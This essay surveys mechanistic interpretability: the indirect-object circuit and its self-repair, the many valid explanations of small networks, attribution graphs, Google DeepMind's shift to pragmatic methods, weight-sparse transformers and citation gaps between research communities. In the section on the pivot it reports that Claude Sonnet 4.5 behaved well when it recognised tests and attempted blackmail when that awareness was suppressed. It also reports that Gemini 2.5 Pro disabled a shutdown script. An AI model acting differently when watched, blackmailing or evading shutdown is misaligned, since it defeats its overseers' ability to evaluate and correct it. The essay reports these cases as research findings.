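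They left the MLP layers running throughout. Removing any single MLP layer other than the first did little harm, but the model could not do the task when all of them were removed. So the 26 heads reproduce the behaviour only in combination with MLP layers that the circuit does not explain.

Wang and colleagues reported most of these gaps themselves, and their study still became a model for others. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the same task in the same network, partly because the answer is a single token and partly because results can be compared with earlier work. An AI agent that appears to rediscover this circuit may just be recalling it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 lists the circuit's "canonical" heads and credits the work to Anthropic, although most of the team were at Redwood Research.

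### When the network repairs itself

The most surprising discovery was the backup heads, which took over the copying when Wang and colleagues switched off all three name movers. The correct name's lead fell by only 5%. The researchers added the eight most influential backup heads to the circuit. Four had already been behaving much like name movers, but one had been attending mainly to the wrong name. The researchers guessed that this self-repair comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it doesn't depend on any single part.

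Self-repair makes ablation hard to interpret. If a head adds 3 points to the correct name's lead, and a backup adds 2.8 when that head is missing, removing the head costs only 0.2 points. A researcher who ranks heads by how much damage their removal causes would wrongly conclude that this one hardly matters. This error differs from the one in the microprocessor study, where removing a part could make it look more specialised than it was. An engineer who removes a component from a radio can usually assume that the others keep working as before, but self-repair breaks that assumption.

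### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Reverse engineering also suggests that there is one correct diagram to recover. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested this on networks small enough to list the possible explanations. The main example computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, using two hidden layers of three neurons each.

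They ran every possible subgraph as a separate network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each of these circuits, they listed every reading of its neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that fitted the activations. They found 45,543 readings in all, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

One neuron can have several readings because someone has to decide which activations count as "on". If a neuron's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one input is 1 and 0.9 when both are, a cut-off of 0.3 makes it an OR gate and a cut-off of 0.7 makes it an AND gate. The choice affects the explanation of the whole network. XOR can be explained as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". These explanations agree on every output, but only the first involves detecting an "or" and cancelling it when both inputs are 1.

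Méloux and colleagues also started from an algorithm and looked for it in the network. They tested a match by changing an intermediate value in the algorithm, making the corresponding change in the network and comparing the outputs. Two different algorithms passed this test perfectly, with a total of 159 ways to match them to neurons.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. Choosing the smallest circuit did not narrow these to a single explanation. Networks that had to compute several functions at once had fewer explanations, but the decline levelled off after four functions. The decline is still encouraging because language models do many things. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few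 layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

Some of this variety may be harmless. If a network has two working routes to the answer, both circuits are real, and a complete explanation would include both. Many of the 85 circuits would probably fail Wang and colleagues' completeness test because they leave out other routes. Conflicting interpretations of a single circuit are harder to dismiss, because a neuron cannot serve only as an OR gate and only as an AND gate in the same computation. Méloux and colleagues suggest either adopting stricter criteria or accepting explanations that are useful without being unique. They concede that the problem might fade in large language models, but they think this has to be shown.

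Researchers have already disagreed about real models in this way. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour. A third study found that both were partly right but could not be compared because their methods differed.

### What the attribution graphs left out

In March 2025 Anthropic applied circuit analysis to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model in public use. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) built circuits from learned features instead of attention heads. Its tool, the cross-layer transcoder, is related to the sparse autoencoder and imitates what the MLP layers do, using a few active features at a time. The researchers draw an attribution graph for a given prompt, which shows how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the next word.

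*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) used these graphs to study how the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The graph ran from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento", so it was using the intermediate step. They also found that the model often picks a rhyming word before it starts writing the line that ends with it.

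The best transcoder for a smaller 18-layer model reproduced the model's most likely next word in only about half of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues add error nodes to hold whatever the features missed. These nodes make the graph's output match the model's exactly, whether or not the features explain anything. Reproducing the behaviour is therefore not evidence for the explanation here, although it was for Wang and colleagues.

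Ameisen and colleagues measure how much their graphs leave unexplained. In the 18-layer model, 61% of the influence on the output ran from the input words through features alone. A more lenient score that gives credit for partly explained steps was 80%. Pruning the graphs to a readable size lowers both figures. In one disguised request for malware, nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused.

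The graphs also take the model's attention as given. When asked what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, the model answers "B". The graph traces this answer to a feature for text that follows "(b)", but doesn't show how the model knew that 1945 was right. Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

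The graphs may also misrepresent what the model does. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by making the same change in the graph and in the model. The effects were similar one layer later but grew less similar over further layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports one reason, using a toy model whose true circuit was known. The transcoder could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of direct links from input to output, and common sparsity penalties favored this replacement. The resulting graph predicts the right answer but leaves out the intermediate steps that researchers are looking for.

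Other laboratories pursued this work despite these results. Researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind, published replications and extensions on the Neuronpedia website. There, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath compare the work to biology rather than engineering. Biologists are used to partial explanations of systems that nobody designed, so the comparison sets a more realistic standard but also makes it less clear when an explanation is finished.

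### Whether circuits recur

A detailed account of GPT-2 Small is of little use to someone worried about a much larger model unless the two models work in similar ways, as the universality claim predicts. Wang and colleagues assumed such a similarity when they compared their study to biologists' work on model organisms.

The evidence for universality is still mostly a list of examples. Researchers first described induction heads in tiny models and later found them in GPT-2 Small, where they do a different job. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers using rough rules, such as one that favours answers ending in 5 when the last digits are 6 and 9. Ameisen and colleagues note that other researchers had already reported rules of this kind. However, researchers who looked briefly at GPT-2 Medium, the next size up from GPT-2 Small, found a small set of heads that directly affect the answer, but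 not all of them attend to the two names.

Universality is also hard to test when the same behavior can be explained in more than one way. If two networks each allow 1,000 circuits for a task, there are a million pairs to compare, so finding one similar pair would be very weak evidence of universality. Comparing only one circuit from each network could be just as misleading, because another pair might have matched. Features have the same problem, since two sparse autoencoders can find different features in the same network.

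### Google DeepMind changes its goal

In late 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up complete reverse engineering as its goal. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives disappointment with the field's progress, including its own, as one reason. Self-repair made its experiments harder to interpret, and dictionaries such as SAEs left errors that showed no sign of disappearing. Models had also begun to reason at length and use tools, which existing methods handled badly. They had started to behave in ways that seemed more urgent to study, too, such as deceiving people or noticing that they were being tested.

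The team now starts from a goal that would help make very capable AI safe, then chooses a proxy task, which is a task on today's models that tracks progress towards that goal. They try the simplest methods first, including just asking the model or reading its written reasoning, and turn to more elaborate ones only if these fail. Exploratory projects get about two weeks to show promise. The team also wants a stronger reason to study GPT-2 Small or toy models than it did before, because their quirks may not carry over to larger models.

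The team's work on SAEs in 2024 persuaded them that they needed this discipline. They had judged SAEs on reconstructing activations accurately with few latents, and the scores improved. But nobody could say what a given reconstruction error meant for understanding the model, and the team felt they had learned little in the first six months. They learned much more from testing SAEs on practical tasks, even though the results were often poor.

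Their main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it noticed one. Anthropic's researchers used the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts as a steering vector representing being evaluated. When they subtracted this vector from the activations during the tests, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. SAEs did no better than this simple method, despite years of work on them, partly in the hope of finding cleaner directions.

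The example shows that a partial understanding can be useful, but the 8% is not a precise measure of how the model behaves when it detects no sign of being observed. The vector itself might have carried some misaligned content, though Google DeepMind considers this unlikely. Several other vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it attempt blackmail, one of the behaviours the tests looked for. The researchers had to investigate further to decide which intervention to trust, and that decision required some understanding of the model.

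In another case, the team did not look inside the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. Its written reasoning suggested it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers told it that shutdown did, it always complied.

### The defence of complete understanding

Days later, Leo Gao of OpenAI replied in a personal essay, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares practical methods to debugging by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger, which can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. He also argues that an alignment method is more likely to keep working on future models if people know why it works on current ones.

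Gao argues that the ambitious programme does have ways to measure progress. Researchers can replace a feature's activations with those its explanation predicts and see how much worse the model performs, or test circuits with increasingly strict forms of ablation. He concedes that every existing method scores zero on the strictest existing tests. Researchers therefore use weaker tests, and they have little incentive to adopt stricter ones, because a more rigorous paper may look no more impressive than an earlier one. He proposes that the field give more credit for rigour.

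A reader of the essay objected that full understanding is impossible because a model contains too much detail for a person to hold in mind. Answering one question at a time would not help, the reader argued, because one would still have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that could change the answer. The reader had once hoped for explanations that were robust without being complete, but became less optimistic because of self-repair and attention heads that suppress the correct answer. Gao acknowledges that full understanding might not be possible but thinks the potential benefit justifies trying.

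### Networks trained to have circuits

Gao's best evidence came from his own team's project, which changed the network instead of the method. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained, so each neuron had few connections to trace. Across 20 simple tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability.

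One task is to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. An early neuron detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second's output to the end of the text. The circuit has nine connections. Wang and colleagues had needed 26 heads, each with 64 channels, for a task that Gao considers roughly as complex.

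Another circuit determines how many brackets should close a list. It estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. Two brackets give an average of 0.2 in a text of ten tokens but only 0.02 in a text of a hundred, so the researchers predicted that the model would make mistakes on long lists. It did, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is a better test than reproducing known behaviour, because the explanation predicted a mistake nobody had been looking for. The shared mistake also gives some support to universality, although two models can make the same mistake for different reasons, and Gao and colleagues describe shared circuits across sparse and ordinary models only as plausible.

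These sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of the same ability, and the researchers don't expect the method to reach the most capable models. They could not yet keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. To partly get around these limits, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one and learned to translate between their activations. In early tests, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the ordinary model, whose answer changed as expected.

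Morgan's group bred the variation out of their fruit flies before the flies showed Mendel's ratios, and the resulting maps were correct. Gao and colleagues may be simplifying in a similar way, but with a different risk. A laboratory fly has the same chromosomes as a wild one, whereas a network trained with few connections may solve a problem differently from an ordinary network. Because the training pushed these networks towards small circuits, finding such circuits in them is weak evidence that ordinary networks contain them too.

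### Whether practical scores select against understanding

Another objection to the pivot is that judging methods by practical scores may eliminate the research that explains most. Looking inside a model takes a lot of work. If an internal method takes two months and catches 88% of deceptive answers, while a well-written prompt takes an afternoon and catches 90%, a team that goes by the score will drop the internal method, even if it was starting to reveal how the model represents deception. After a few years of such decisions, only methods that beat simple alternatives early would remain.

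Google DeepMind responds that a task can itself test understanding. Researchers can try to uncover a goal deliberately trained into a model, or predict how a small change to a prompt will alter the model's behaviour. The team also wants part of the field to continue curiosity-driven work, and warns that a proxy stops being useful if people optimise for it too hard.

This answers much of the objection, but it still favours ideas that produce results quickly. Bohm's theory made no new predictions in 1952, so it would have failed a two-week trial, yet it later led Bell to his theorem. The ambitious researchers also have a selection problem, since a field can spend years improving reconstruction scores without learning much. Practical scores at least make that failure visible.

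Neither side had prevailed by the summer of 2026. In July, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reported that many of the remaining weights in such models can be explained one at a time, which is not true of ordinary models. Researchers were also still looking for more efficient ways to extract circuits, as in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026). Such work continues the ambitious programme but doesn't answer Google DeepMind's complaint that these methods require too many resources for the largest models.

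### A new goal with familiar concepts

Google DeepMind's pivot changed its standard of success much more than its concepts. The team no longer requires a circuit and will accept an explanation that involves no internal parts. But the steering vector in its main example is a direction in activation space, and so is the linear probe that had outperformed its SAEs. Both fit the weak version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which networks represent some concepts as directions. The team still uses individual directions but no longer tries to break the whole network into them.

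A leading team dropped the goal within about a year, which is evidence against strong lock-in. But switching was unusually easy for this team. It kept its tools and skills, had access to the newest models and, by its own account, had considerable freedom in choosing its work. A doctoral student halfway through a thesis on circuits would lose more by switching. The team believes that most people in the field still prefer curiosity-driven science, but finds it hard to tell how many are pursuing complete reverse engineering.

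The new standard may even help the old concepts last, although it allows any method that works. A method based on a different unit could in principle win at once, but it would probably lose its first few comparisons because it would be competing with steering vectors and probes that people have refined for years. In Arthur's model, an option with few adopters loses in much the same way.

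## Who cites whom in interpretability

Newcomers to interpretability learn where to start from tutorials, guides and reference lists, and rarely test every framework before choosing one. An approach missing from these sources has to reach its first users some other way. Computational linguists have complained since about 2023 that mechanistic interpretability overlooks years of earlier work on language models. Citation research in other fields suggests how much harm such omissions can do and what evidence is needed to prove them.

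### How citations built a belief about muscle disease

Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced one medical belief through its whole literature. Inclusion body myositis is a disease that destroys muscle. Many researchers believed that patients' muscle fibres produce β-amyloid, a protein best known from Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein damages the fibres. Greenberg found 242 papers that discussed this belief, linked by 675 citations. He recorded which papers contained experimental data and whether each citation supported the belief.

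The most influential data came from four papers by a single laboratory, two of which probably reported mostly the same results. Six other papers contained data that weakened or contradicted the belief. For example, three independent laboratories had examined 35 patients in total and found no affected muscle fibres in 28 of them and five or fewer in each of the other seven, although a typical sample contains thousands of fibres.

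The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to this evidence, and the six critical papers received 6%. The laboratory behind the supportive papers had also written two of the critical ones, so rivalry between laboratories doesn't explain the difference. Its members left one of these two uncited, although they cited other data on β-amyloid 104 times. Nobody published a rebuttal of the critical data.

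Review articles caused much of the damage. Suppose ten papers cite a review, and the review cites four experiments. Those 14 citations form 40 chains from a paper to an experiment. If the review leaves out a fifth experiment, readers of all ten papers won't find it by following these chains. In Greenberg's network, 95% of the chains passed through four reviews by one research group. Some authors also presented guesses as facts. One paper suggested that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes", and a later paper, citing it, stated that the deposits come first.

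Greenberg then simulated a network in which everyone who made the claim also cited the critical evidence available at the time. Five of the six neglected papers became authorities. This is a single case, which he chose himself, and the critical papers may have had faults that nobody wrote down. But researchers have since used a similar method in *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*, tracing two often-repeated claims about irrigation through thousands of documents to look for citation chains that ended in a document that gave no source or didn't contain the claim.

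### Why large fields keep the same canon

A field can also favour its best-known papers without anyone avoiding contrary evidence. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers. They found that the ranking of a subject's 50 most cited papers is more stable in larger subjects, with a year-to-year rank correlation of 0.25 at 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 at 100,000. When electrical engineering grew from 10,000 to 100,000 papers a year, the share of citations that went to the top 1% of papers rose from 8.6% to 16.7%.

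Chu and Evans suggest that people with too much to read judge a new paper by its relation to famous ones, so authors cite those papers to show where their own work belongs. Even experienced researchers cited famous papers more often as their fields grew. Chu and Evans could not rule out other causes, although field size still mattered after they controlled for the passage of time.

Mechanistic interpretability is too small a field for this effect to be strong there. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports that a keyword search of Web of Science found 3 publications for 2022, 9 for 2023 and 23 for 2024. Such searches miss most preprints and forum posts, but even 100 times the 2024 count would be only 2,300.

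AI research as a whole is much larger than interpretability research. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, counted 19,800 papers at five leading conferences in 2025, up from 2,445 in 2017. A reviewer who faces that many papers may well look for a few familiar references to place one about features or circuits. Papers with "language model" among their keywords numbered fewer than 340 a year until 2022 and reached 3,720 in 2025, so many people who now study language models probably arrived after the older interpretability community had done much of its work.

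### A word coined against saliency maps

The main account from that community is Saphra and Wiegreffe's *Mechanistic?* (2024), which calls the present confusion a historical accident that began in computer vision. In 2020, vision was the centre of machine learning, and its main interpretability method was the saliency map, which colours each pixel of an image by how much a small change in it would alter the network's output. If slightly brightening one pixel raises the "dog" score by 0.05, and brightening another by the same amount raises it by 0.001, the map marks the first as 50 times as important.

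A saliency map shows where in an image the evidence lies but not how the network uses it, and by 2020 several studies had cast doubt on such maps. Chris Olah, the lead author of *Zoom In*, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency maps. The distinction was useful within computer vision, where Saphra and Wiegreffe agree that the approach was new.

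Some of the researchers behind the early circuits work then moved to Anthropic, and in 2021 they turned from images to language. Since 2016, researchers in natural language processing (NLP) had already been publishing focused studies of what language models represent. They held a dedicated workshop, BlackboxNLP, in 2018, and the main computational linguistics conference, ACL, added an interpretability track in 2020.

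NLP researchers only occasionally borrowed saliency maps. They mostly examined the geometry of word vectors, traced which words attention heads linked, looked for neurons that responded to grammar or sentiment, and trained probes to read information from a layer. The newer mechanistic community now uses all of these methods. The word "mechanistic" marked a real difference in vision research, but in language research it separated two groups doing much the same thing.

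### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four ways people use the word "mechanistic". Three imaginary studies, one in each column of results below, illustrate the differences. In the first, a computational linguist switches off neurons in a translation model and measures the effect. In the second, a member of the newer community lists what the latents of an SAE respond to, without changing any of them. In the third, another linguist tries to explain a model using only its inputs and outputs.

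| Sense | What it covers | Linguist switches off neurons | Newer researcher lists latents | Linguist studies answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network | Yes | No | No |
| Broad technical | Research that describes a network's internals | Yes | Yes | No |
| Narrow cultural | Research from the mechanistic interpretability community | No | Yes | No |
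| Broad cultural | Any interpretability research | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Of the first two studies, one is "mechanistic" only in the narrow technical sense and the other only in the narrow cultural sense. A newcomer who searches for "mechanistic" work can therefore miss a careful experiment by a linguist and find a much looser one by someone in the newer community. Jacob Andreas, an NLP researcher, wrote that the difference seemed to be mainly "the authors' social network".

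Some researchers have proposed an even stricter technical definition, which requires explaining the whole path from input to output. It would exclude most early work on circuits. Induction heads, for example, account for only one step in how a model continues the sequence ABABA with another B.

The term "mechanistic interpretability" has broadened. According to a forum post for newcomers, *What did “scheming” and “mech interp” mean pre-2023?*, it used to mean reverse engineering and now covers any use of a model's internals to understand its behaviour. People now call the original aim "ambitious" mechanistic interpretability. One reader replied that using the word for methods unrelated to mechanisms "seems perverse". *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) instead proposes limiting the field to explanations that are causal and falsifiable, among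 other conditions. Neither definition depends on who did the research, so much of the older NLP work would count under both.

### What newcomers were not told

Many members of the newer community came from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning, drawn to the subject by arguments that advanced AI might threaten human survival. Until mid-2023, they shared most of their results on blogs, on forums such as LessWrong, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some people in AI safety advised against publishing because they feared the findings would speed up dangerous capabilities.

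These habits kept the two groups apart. Saphra and Wiegreffe think many NLP researchers did not know that the newer community existed, so they could not have cited its work. Members of the newer community may in turn have taken the NLP researchers' absence from the forums as a lack of interest.

Tutorials passed the gap on to newcomers. Popular guides to mechanistic interpretability often began their account of the language model literature in 2021 or 2022, at least five years after the first focused NLP studies. Like the reviews in Greenberg's network, such a guide can keep readers from finding the work it omits, even if its writer only wanted a short reading list.

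The clearest example is activation patching, which swaps activations between two runs of a model. Wang and colleagues used a version of it to find their circuit. In a popular 2022 guide, Neel Nanda credited the method to a paper on model editing from the same year, but two groups had already applied it to neural networks in 2020. Nanda also counted patching as mechanistic interpretability but placed the paper he credited for it outside the field.

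When the newer community began publishing at conferences, several NLP researchers complained on social media. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, wrote that one paper on controlling language models failed to engage with a large body of work from the previous five years. Andreas joked that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again".

Crediting the wrong people is unfair to those who did the work, but it does little harm to the science, since patching works equally well whoever thought of it first. Greenberg's case was worse because the neglected papers contained evidence against the belief. The important question for interpretability is therefore whether the older literature contained warnings that the newer community needed.

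In 2018 and 2019, NLP researchers found that many probes seemed to extract more information from random word vectors than from trained ones. A successful probe was therefore poor evidence that a network had learned anything, and researchers began to use stricter baselines and simpler probes. In 2025, Heap and colleagues reported a similar problem with SAEs trained on transformers with random weights. The methods differ, and some people who built SAEs may have known about the earlier results. But anyone who had followed the dispute over probes would have had good reason to test SAEs on a random network first.

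NLP researchers had also argued over whether attention patterns explain a model's output and whether one can understand a large model by studying single neurons. Saphra and Wiegreffe see the same debates starting again in the newer community. They point out that SAEs, like earlier methods of neuron analysis, require resource-intensive experiments to confirm that what they find affects the model's behaviour.

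Saphra and Wiegreffe's account has some limits as evidence. They belong to the older community, and their own papers are among the work they describe as overlooked. The complaints they quote are mostly short posts from people in the same position. These posts show that the omissions happened and caused resentment, but not how common they were.

The founders, Olah and colleagues, acknowledged some of the earlier work they drew on. They wrote that their claims about features and universality "aren't totally novel" and that three of their seven arguments about curve detectors were classic methods from visual neuroscience. Their essay was about an image classifier, so readers could not reasonably have expected it to discuss NLP much. The omissions began to matter when others applied the framework to language.

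### A large citation graph with one label

*From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) provides the best figures on how the older community's work has spread. It covers every paper from two leading NLP conferences, ACL and EMNLP, between 2018 and 2023, plus the works that these papers cite and the works that cite them, for a total of 185,384 papers. Conference records supplied the topics of the original papers, and a classifier predicted the rest.

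Interpretability papers were well cited, and most of their citations came from papers on other topics. A random interpretability paper from the 2023 conferences has a 57.1% chance of having more citations than a random machine translation paper from the same conferences. Interpretability papers also often lay on the shortest path between other papers in the citation graph. By this measure, only papers on large language models were more central.

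Mosbach and colleagues also surveyed 138 people, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability. All but five considered interpretability research important, and 60% of those outside the subfield said it had given them ideas for their own work. Most thought that progress in NLP over the previous five years would have been slower without interpretability research, but still possible. The people who read the most of this research were less impressed by it. The researchers distributed the survey through their own networks, social media and mailing lists, so it probably attracted people who already cared about the subject.

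The researchers annotated 556 papers by hand. They found that many new methods drew heavily on interpretability findings, but the most influential papers on other topics tended to cite such findings without depending on them. A high citation count can therefore exaggerate how much a finding changed later work.

None of these figures measures the split between the two communities. The graph uses one label, "interpretability and analysis", for both linguists' probing studies and circuit studies. It also grew outwards from ACL and EMNLP papers, so it could include a forum post only if the post was connected to a conference paper and recorded in the database. The conference papers stop in 2023, when the newer community had only recently started to publish formally.

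Mosbach and colleagues establish that the older NLP interpretability research was easy to find, since it was published at the main language conferences and was popular there. Grete Hermann's objection to von Neumann's proof, by contrast, went unread partly because it appeared in an obscure journal. Researchers who missed the NLP work had probably not looked at those conferences, or had assumed that work without the word "mechanistic" was about something else.

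### A study that could settle the matter

Nobody seems to have published a citation study of mechanistic interpretability, although suitable methods exist. *Open Tabular Insight Extraction* (Gomm, de Rijke and Hulsebos, 2026) develops one for research on getting answers from tables of data, which several groups work on under different names, such as "table question answering" and "text-to-SQL" (translating questions into database queries).

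Gomm and colleagues examined 181 works and labelled nearly all of them by the name each used for its task. They listed the 18,243 pairs in which the first work could have cited the second because the second came out earlier or in the same year. The first work did cite the second in 10.6% of pairs with the same label and 1.8% of pairs with different labels, a ratio of about six to one. When they shuffled the labels among the works 10,000 times, the random labels almost never produced so high a ratio.

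People cite work on their own topic, so a high ratio alone doesn't prove that they neglect anything. Gomm and colleagues therefore also compared systems by the abilities they shared. Within a label, the citation rate rose from 5.6% to 18.5% as systems had more abilities in common. Across labels, it never exceeded 3%, however similar the systems were. This is much better evidence that a name can divide a field, though a missing citation doesn't prove that someone was unaware of a paper.

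A similar study of interpretability would need to label each paper by the community of its lead authors and by its method, such as probing, patching or sparse coding. For the community label, Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest assigning authors to the newer community if they entered the field through it or through AI safety, and to the older one if they have close ties to interpretability research at ACL. People with both backgrounds would need a third category.

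Suppose papers cite 8% of the earlier papers they could cite from their own community, and 4% of those from the other community. If the rates among papers about probing are 15% and 14%, the two communities cite different work mainly because they study different things. If those rates are 15% and 5%, the critics are right, because researchers are overlooking the other community's work on the same method.

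The researchers should count citations in each direction separately, since one community may cite the other without being cited much in return. They should also check, as Greenberg did, whether papers with negative results are cited less than those with positive ones. Repeating the count for each year from 2021 to 2026 would show whether the gap is closing.

Collecting the papers would be the hardest part of mapping these citations. *Mechanist* (2026), which describes an AI system for research on the mechanisms inside models, had to add blogs that academic databases do not index, and reports that people often describe closely related mechanisms in different terms. A search for "mechanistic interpretability" would miss most of the older work and make the communities look more separate than they are.

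A smaller, easier check would be to sort the references of the three founding papers, on circuits in vision models, circuits in transformers and superposition. No count of this kind seems to exist either. Each cited work could be counted once, by where it first appeared: a computational linguistics venue, a neuroscience journal, the neural-network literature from before 2000, or anywhere else. *Zoom In* is about vision, so it would be a poor test for citations of linguistics. Anthropic's 2021 report on transformers would be a fairer test because NLP researchers had already studied transformers for several years.

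Co-authorship is another measure of a split. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) examined 6,442 conference papers on AI safety and AI ethics and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one of the two groups. They preferred co-authorship to citations because people cite for many reasons, while writing a paper together requires real engagement. However, two groups can read each other closely without working together, so co-authorship data would not settle the complaint about missing citations.

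### Signs of a merger

The return of saliency-style methods is a good sign that the old boundary has weakened. Activation patching is slow because it runs the model once per component, so testing 10,000 components takes 10,000 runs. A gradient gives the slope of the output with respect to every activation at once, so researchers can estimate all 10,000 effects from a few runs. If an activation is 3 in one run and 1 in the other, and the slope is 0.5, replacing the 3 with the 1 should change the output by about (1 − 3) × 0.5 = −1.

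Saliency maps use the same kind of slope, applied to pixels instead of activations inside the network. The estimate can also fail because the output may not change in a straight line between the two values, but researchers can deal with this by patching the most promising components directly. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite the revival as evidence that the newer community has given up its original definition. It is also evidence against strong lock-in, because once researchers had a use for the method, they took it back even though their field's name was meant to exclude it.

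Researchers from the two communities have also started to work together. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) brought together researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several safety organisations with academics such as David Bau and Mor Geva. Geva also helped produce the NLP citation graph and organise a 2024 workshop on mechanistic interpretability. Barez and colleagues, in their 2026 review, present probes, attribution and concept-based methods from the older literature as possible complements to mechanistic analysis, and in some cases as substitutes for it.

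A few well-connected people can make two research communities look more merged than they are. In Roytburg and Miller's study, 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between safety and ethics. In 2024 Saphra and Wiegreffe reported that the newer community was submitting more work to general machine learning conferences but still avoided the specialised NLP tracks. Nanda conceded the point at a BlackboxNLP panel. ACL's preprint policy had been one obstacle, but it has since changed.

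### What the newcomers brought

Saphra and Wiegreffe criticise the newer community's reading habits but credit it with making interpretability popular. Charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to where it does the most good, have given millions in research grants. The MATS training programme has brought in people from outside machine learning since 2021. Many NLP researchers began to call their work mechanistic, partly because students and funders were looking for that word.

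The older field was growing before most of this attention arrived. According to Mosbach and colleagues, ACL and EMNLP published 90 papers on interpretability and analysis in 2020 and 160 in 2023, the fastest growth of any track that existed throughout that period. The newcomers' funding depends partly on the belief that interpretability will make advanced AI safer, and some of it could disappear if AI safety researchers stop believing this.

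The separation between the two communities may have helped at first. Kevin Zollman's models suggest that groups who know less about each other's results can keep pursuing more approaches. NLP researchers had described individual attention heads that behaved predictably, while the Anthropic team worked out how pairs of heads interact to form induction heads, which impressed people in both communities. But separation has this benefit only if the groups try different things. When one group unknowingly repeats the other's experiments, they lose time and explore nothing new, although the repetition can confirm a result.

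If mechanistic interpretability researchers had read NLP work more closely, they would probably have adopted better controls sooner but ended up with similar concepts. In 2013, years before anyone spoke of mechanistic interpretability, NLP researchers popularized adding and subtracting word vectors, so that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". They also looked for meaning in directions and single neurons, and some of them used sparse codes. The split between the two communities therefore helps explain why researchers had to learn some lessons twice, but it explains much less about why they settled on features and directions.

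## Framings that were dropped, and some that returned

Researchers were using alternatives to features and directions before mechanistic interpretability had a name. Some combined concepts by multiplying vectors, some followed a network's activity over time, and others divided activation space into regions. More recently, researchers have tried splitting up a network's weights, or training a second model to describe activations in plain language. Most of these approaches lost attention for reasons such as a change in how engineers built networks or the arrival of an easier tool, and nobody seems to have refuted any of them outright.

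### Multiplying instead of adding

If a network represents a sentence by adding up one direction per word, it can't distinguish "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats", because a sum is the same in any order. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed solving this with tensor products. A filler vector stands for an element, such as "cats", and a role vector stands for a position, such as the subject of the sentence. Multiplying every number in the filler by every number in the role binds the two, so the unit of representation is a filler in a role rather than a concept by itself.

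Suppose "cats" is (1, 2), "dogs" is (3, 1), the subject role is (1, 1) and the object role is (1, −1). Adding the two nouns gives (4, 3) in either order. Binding "cats" to the subject role gives (1, 1, 2, 2), and binding "dogs" to the object role gives (3, −3, 1, −1). These add up to (4, −2, 3, 1), which represents "cats chase dogs". The total for "dogs chase cats" is (4, 2, 3, −1), so the two sentences have different vectors.

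The binding is also reversible, so we can recover the subject of the first sentence from its vector, which splits into the pairs (4, −2) and (3, 1). We multiply each pair by the subject role, number by number, then add the results and halve the sum. The first pair gives (4 − 2) / 2 = 1 and the second gives (3 + 1) / 2 = 2, so the result is (1, 2), the vector for "cats". Halving works here because the two roles are at right angles, but a similar calculation works as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others.

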